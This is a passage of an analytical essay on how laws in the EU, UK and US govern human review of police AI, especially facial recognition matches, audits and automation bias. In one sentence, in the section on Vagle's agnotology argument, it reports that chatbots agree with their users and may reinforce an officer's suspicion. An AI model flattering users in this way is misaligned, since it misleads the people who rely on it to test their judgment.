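Institutions can see patterns that an officer reviewing a single alert can't, such as the fact that eight of London's ten false alerts involved black people. They can also ask whether a camera is worth its cost, or whether the watchlist has grown too long. But institutions are slow, and a council may know less about the software than the supplier advising it. San Francisco's quick reversal on lethal police robots may show that democratic review worked, or that the first vote involved little thought. A public hearing also can't help someone whom police wrongly stop months later.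 Institutional oversight works better as a condition for using a system than as a replacement for the officer who checks a person's identity.

The last option, which Green also considers, is to forbid some uses. A ban makes sense where no realistic reviewer could prevent serious harm, or where the objection isn't about errors. Autonomous machines that use force on people are the clearest candidate, because the arguments about mercy and refusal both count against them. A ban on armed robots would also be easier to enforce than one on office software, since AI often arrives inside products an agency already owns, and an agency is less likely to acquire an armed robot unintentionally.

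### Liberty's demands and the police case for speed

Besides a named human, Liberty asks the British government for openness about police use of AI, limits on the data police feed into it, independent testing before and during use, training for officers, an auditable record of how each system reached its decisions, a right for affected people to know about and challenge those decisions, and a regulator with the power to enforce all this.

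The case for AI in policing starts with officers' workload. According to Police1, AI can speed up report writing, help analyse video, and find patterns across records that are stored separately. Ranalli agrees that AI can make agencies more efficient, provided that users verify its output. But Vagle cites a 2024 study in which AI did not make police report writing any faster. Careful verification also uses up some of the time that the software saves, so a force that counts only the time saved is assuming that its officers will check very little.

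The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Police1 also wants training, written records, known error rates and rules in place before a system is introduced. It warns commanders that defence lawyers will ask for all of these in court. The two sides disagree mainly about who should do the checking. Police1 gives the job to police leaders, while Liberty wants independent testers, a regulator and the people affected to take part.

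The Osorio case supports Liberty on this point because, by Osorio's account, the police department's own policy on face matches did not prevent his arrest. A duty to disclose the match could have alerted the court before the arrest.

Liberty's demand for auditable records is less clear. A face-matching system can store the image it received, the candidates it returned and their scores, and a police force should keep all of these. But the system's scores usually can't be explained in terms a layperson would understand. If the demand requires such explanations, it would amount to a ban on most facial recognition.

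Vagle thinks this opacity is central to the problem. He draws on *agnotology*, the study of how people and institutions deliberately produce ignorance. In his view, holding anyone accountable for a technology requires knowing how it works internally and how well it suits its task. AI companies prevent the first kind of knowledge by keeping their designs and data secret. The software presents a single confident answer, which discourages officers from looking for contrary evidence. Chatbots make matters worse by agreeing with their users, so they may reinforce an officer's existing suspicion of someone instead of testing it.

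Some police writers claim that automation instead makes officers more accountable. Software that records every search leaves evidence that a hunch doesn't. Vagle accepts that this may be true of some uses, but expects hidden knowledge and automation bias to cancel most of the benefit. Neither side offers figures that would settle the question.

Vagle's leading example, the Lipps case, suggests that he puts too much weight on what happens inside the software. By Lipps's account, the match was to a fake identity card, so an engineer who examined the program might have found nothing wrong with it. Vagle's point about answers that discourage further investigation fits the case much better. It also leads to an easier remedy, because a police department can require independent evidence before an arrest without waiting for software that explains itself.

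## What the law requires of human reviewers

According to Osorio, the Florence police's written policy did not stop a detective from treating a face match as enough for an arrest. A law can do more than a policy because courts and regulators can enforce it. But most law on police AI governs when police may use a system, and only a few provisions address the person who checks its output.

We can judge those provisions by whether they would give a reviewer four things: information about how the system goes wrong, enough time to check its output, the authority to reject that output, and a duty to record reasons. The first three are part of meaningful human control. Written reasons let others check afterwards whether the reviewer thought about the case.

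### European Union

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules on human reviewers. It classes some uses of AI as *high-risk*, including software that identifies people at a distance by their faces, and police tools that assess evidence or someone's risk of offending. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

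- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is behaving oddly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 14 applies mainly to suppliers. Article 26 requires the police force, or whoever else uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time for review, although a court might decide that an officer who has four seconds to check each match lacks support.

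Awareness of automation bias may do little by itself to reduce it. Participants in the time-pressure experiment knew their system's error rate and still changed some correct answers to its incorrect ones.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes face searches. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But a country can exempt police, border and asylum authorities by law if it considers the rule disproportionate. Police may therefore not need a second check, even though a mistaken match can lead to an arrest.

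For retrospective searches, police must request approval from a judge or another authority whose decisions are binding, in advance or within 48 hours. They don't need approval to make an initial identification of a suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. That exception seems to cover the most common kind of search, in which a detective has a picture of an unknown thief. Police must still note each use in the case file, and they may not rely solely on the output to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

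Article 5 has restricted live identification by police in public places since February 2025. It allows such identification only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

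National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. London's deployments, with about 17,000 people on the watchlist, would be very hard to justify under these conditions.

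The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as originally passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply. Data protection regulators will generally supervise police biometric systems, but each country decides how far it can fine its public bodies.

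The Act exempts national security and military uses. Camera gun detection doesn't seem to be on the high-risk list, because the software detects objects and does not identify people. The list does include systems that dispatch emergency services, so a gunshot sensor that requests a patrol car might count as high-risk. If so, and if both systems were in Europe, Article 14 would cover the sensor in High Point but not the camera at Kenwood High School.

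Statewatch, a civil liberties group, warned the British government against copying the Act, saying its safeguards were vague and could be circumvented. The exemption from the second check supports that criticism. It is weaker for retrospective searches, because a note in every case file would improve on much current practice elsewhere.

European police are already subject to Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by May 2018. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have adverse legal effects on someone or significantly affect them. National law can allow exceptions, but it must give people at least the right to human intervention. Data protection regulators and courts enforce these rules.

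Article 11 doesn't describe what the human must know or do. A police force could argue that any officer's approval means the decision was not "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder in 2023, when it ruled under a similarly worded law that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If courts read Article 11 the same way, a match that officers almost always follow could count as an automated decision, even if an officer approved it.

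### The United Kingdom's current rules

Britain has no comprehensive statute on police facial recognition. That makes it harder for forces to understand the legal basis for retrospective searches and which safeguards apply, according to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a summary of the police inspectorate's November 2026 report. Police rely on common law powers, limited by data protection, equality and human rights law. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) estimated that a Croydon resident who wanted to understand the cameras on the local high street would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's own policies and assessments.

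National guidance requires a superintendent to authorise each deployment of live facial recognition in writing. In an emergency, an inspector can give the authorisation, but a superintendent must then confirm or stop the deployment. This creates a written record of the decision to use the camera. When the camera flags someone, an officer decides whether to approach, and the consultation describes no equivalent record of that decision.

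An officer who arrests someone must personally suspect them, on reasonable grounds. A superior's order is not enough, so in principle the law already prevents an officer from simply following the software's instructions. But the grounds can come from a computer. In 2001, the Court of Appeal accepted that an entry on the police national computer could justify suspecting a man of having a gun. An officer who believes a face match could make the same argument, at least if nothing in front of him contradicts the match.

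The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Police can make more solely automated decisions than before, provided they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and give them access to a human. Decisions based on sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone, still need the person's explicit consent or specific legal authority.

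The safeguards have a large exception for policing. A police force can withhold them where applying them would, for example, prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. It must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable, which can be after the decision has taken effect.

The word "meaningful" could rule out rubber-stamping, but the Act doesn't define it in terms of training, time or authority. It requires forces to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and it lets ministers add detail through regulations. The same Act removed the duty on police to log their justification for consulting personal data in automated systems. The government considered these entries burdensome and of little value because officers who look up data improperly are unlikely to record their real reason. However, the change leaves fewer written reasons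 for anyone who later investigates a wrong match. EU law still requires such logs to show the justification.

In Ed Bridges's case in 2020, South Wales Police relied partly on having an officer review every match. The Court of Appeal held that this review did not satisfy the force's duty to investigate whether the software was biased, and noted that humans also make mistakes when identifying people.

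Several bodies share enforcement, including the data protection regulator, which can issue fines and enforcement notices. The inspectorate's findings suggest that rules without active supervision don't achieve much. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their retrospective searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results for England and Wales:

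| Result of the audit requirement | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Sent incomplete information or none | 22 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |

At most 12 of the 43 forces could show that they had done the minimum. Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against state surveillance, adds that forces were not recording how they used the technology, so someone could become a suspect without a documented reason. The group opposes the technology and is summarising an official report, but the audit figures are consistent with its account.

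Some forces also invite outside scrutiny through panels, such as a new one in Cambridgeshire. These panels are usually advisory, so they can question a force's practice but can't make a reviewer explain a particular match.

### What the government proposes

The Home Office consultation on police use of facial recognition closed in February 2026. The government argued that police already have a legal basis for using it, but that the rules are too complicated to give officers or the public confidence in much wider use. It asked who should authorise its use, whether an independent body should sometimes give permission, and what powers a new regulator should have. None of the 17 questions directly covered what the officer who assesses a match should know, or how much time they should have to do so.

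In July, peers asked the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why the new facial recognition law was taking so long while police moved from vans to fixed cameras. She replied that a legal basis existed and that a stronger framework was needed for consistency, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

The government published its plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statute with specific powers and obligations, covering the police and other public bodies. A new independent body would monitor compliance. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that in extreme cases the body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system, and that police technology would need independent testing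 for bias. A statutory code of practice would set detailed standards.

The law would also require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. This could raise the precision of alerts, but the condition is weak in a busy city centre. One of the government's success stories doesn't clearly fit the rule. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaching their conditions. Presumably the software had recognised the other 79 correctly and they had done nothing that justified an arrest.

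The announcement is mostly about institutions and deployments. It mentions the person who judges a match only once, where Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, says he expects a police officer to make the final decision. It doesn't list any duties for that officer, but the code of practice may.

The government and its critics mainly disagree about whether a code is strong enough. Big Brother Watch calls the plans inadequate because codes "offer little legal accountability if breached", and points out that fingerprints and DNA have stronger protection. It wants the government to stop expanding facial recognition until safeguards exist. A code does have some advantages for rules about reviewers, because a regulator can revise it after new experiments or a software update. Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, proposes a compromise in *Response to the UK Government's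 Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026). Parliament would put the general rules and main safeguards in an Act, and secondary legislation would contain the details for specific technologies. The Act could then require trained reviewers and written reasons, and the secondary legislation could set out what the training must cover.

JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants a law that covers any tool used to identify, classify, monitor or profile people for law enforcement, whoever uses it, including local councils and the tax and benefits authorities. A law that covered only facial recognition would leave out risk scores, which human reviewers may find even harder to check, because they can compare two photographs but have no similar way to see whether someone will reoffend.

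*Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, 2026) is an academic response from PROBabLE Futures, a research project on police and court tools whose outputs are probabilities. It draws on the legal, technical and operational expertise of 13 researchers. The project's focus on probability is relevant to any duty to inform reviewers, because a resemblance score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the police have the right person, and an officer who learns only how to operate the software may not realise this.

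In its *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO, the data protection regulator, supports responsible use of facial recognition, provided that data protection law stays central. Of the official bodies, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, has been the most direct about reviewers. According to The Stack, he warned that policing could become "the automated execution of algorithmic outputs". He welcomed the November plans, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks what meaningful oversight will look like in practice, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise.

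The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new law, had not reached Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November. Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry* reports that a parliamentary committee is collecting evidence on police technology until February 2027. Shops and private security firms would get a separate code. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants that code to be mandatory, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*.

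### United States

No general federal statute governs how American police check a face match. The Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, so the judge in Osorio's case could rule on the arrest without a law specific to face matching. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to put human oversight in place for high-impact AI within a year, but agencies can waive the requirement, and it doesn't bind state or local police.

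Several states have passed their own laws. Washington's, which took effect in July 2021, comes closest to describing a competent reviewer. When a public agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, it must ensure "meaningful human review", defined as review or oversight by one or more trained people "who have the authority to alter a decision under review". Their training must cover what the software can and can't do and how to interpret its output.

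Washington's law requires that reviewers have information and authority, but not that they have enough time or give written reasons. Police may not use a facial recognition match "as the sole basis to establish probable cause in a criminal investigation", though they can combine it with other evidence. Prosecutors must tell defendants before trial that police used the technology on them. The law creates no special regulator, so its effect depends largely on defence lawyers and judges.

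A ban on relying solely on a match is only as strong as the other evidence it demands. In Porcha Woodruff's case in Detroit, the line-up meant that the match was not the sole basis for her arrest. Other rules deal with this problem in different ways:

- Maryland's 2024 law requires additional evidence that police obtained independently of the match.
- A legal settlement in 2024 barred Detroit's police from making an arrest based only on a match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. A federal court can enforce it for four years.
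- Virginia prohibits police from including a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant.

Virginia's rule forces detectives to find other evidence, but it could leave a judge unaware that the investigation began with a software match. The judge might then give a witness's identification more weight than it deserves. Maryland's approach avoids this, as long as police also disclose the match.

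These laws cover faces. None of them would have applied to the alert at Kenwood High School, although it is in Maryland.

The clearest new rule in 2026 is California's requirement, in force since 1 January, that police reports written with AI disclose this on every page. The officer must sign to confirm having reviewed the contents and that the facts are true, and the department must keep the AI's first draft. An officer could sign without reading the report, though a false statement could cause trouble in court. Keeping the draft is probably the more useful safeguard, because a defence lawyer can see whether the officer changed anything.

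### When a signature is enough

The table compares what the main rules explicitly require for the reviewer.

| Rule | Information | Time | Authority to reject | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | No | No | No | No |
| UK data protection law as amended in 2025 | Only "meaningful" involvement | No | Only "meaningful" involvement | No |
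| Washington State | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| California, AI-written reports | No | No | Implied, since the officer must vouch for the facts | No, only a signature |

An officer who has taken a one-day course on face matching and has a button to reject matches might approve 200 of them in a shift, after about four seconds each. Her review would probably satisfy Washington's law because she is trained and can alter the decision. In an EU country that had exempted its police from the second check, her force could also cite her training, her authority and the reject button. A lawyer for someone misidentified in a match she approved would have to argue that this oversight was not "effective", or in Britain that it was not "meaningful". Both arguments are reasonable but would be hard to prove without a record of how she decided.

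The AI Act shows how a law can require the wrong records. Remote biometric identification systems must log the time of each use, the database searched, the images that produced a match, and who verified it. After a wrongful arrest, these logs would identify the officer who verified the match, but they would not show whether she had spent only four seconds on the image or had never rejected a match.

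Requiring written reasons would help only if the reasons were specific. If a menu listed "strong resemblance" first, a hurried officer would choose it 200 times. A better form would require her to describe any differences she could see between the two faces and any evidence besides the match that pointed to this person. The software could record the time she took automatically.
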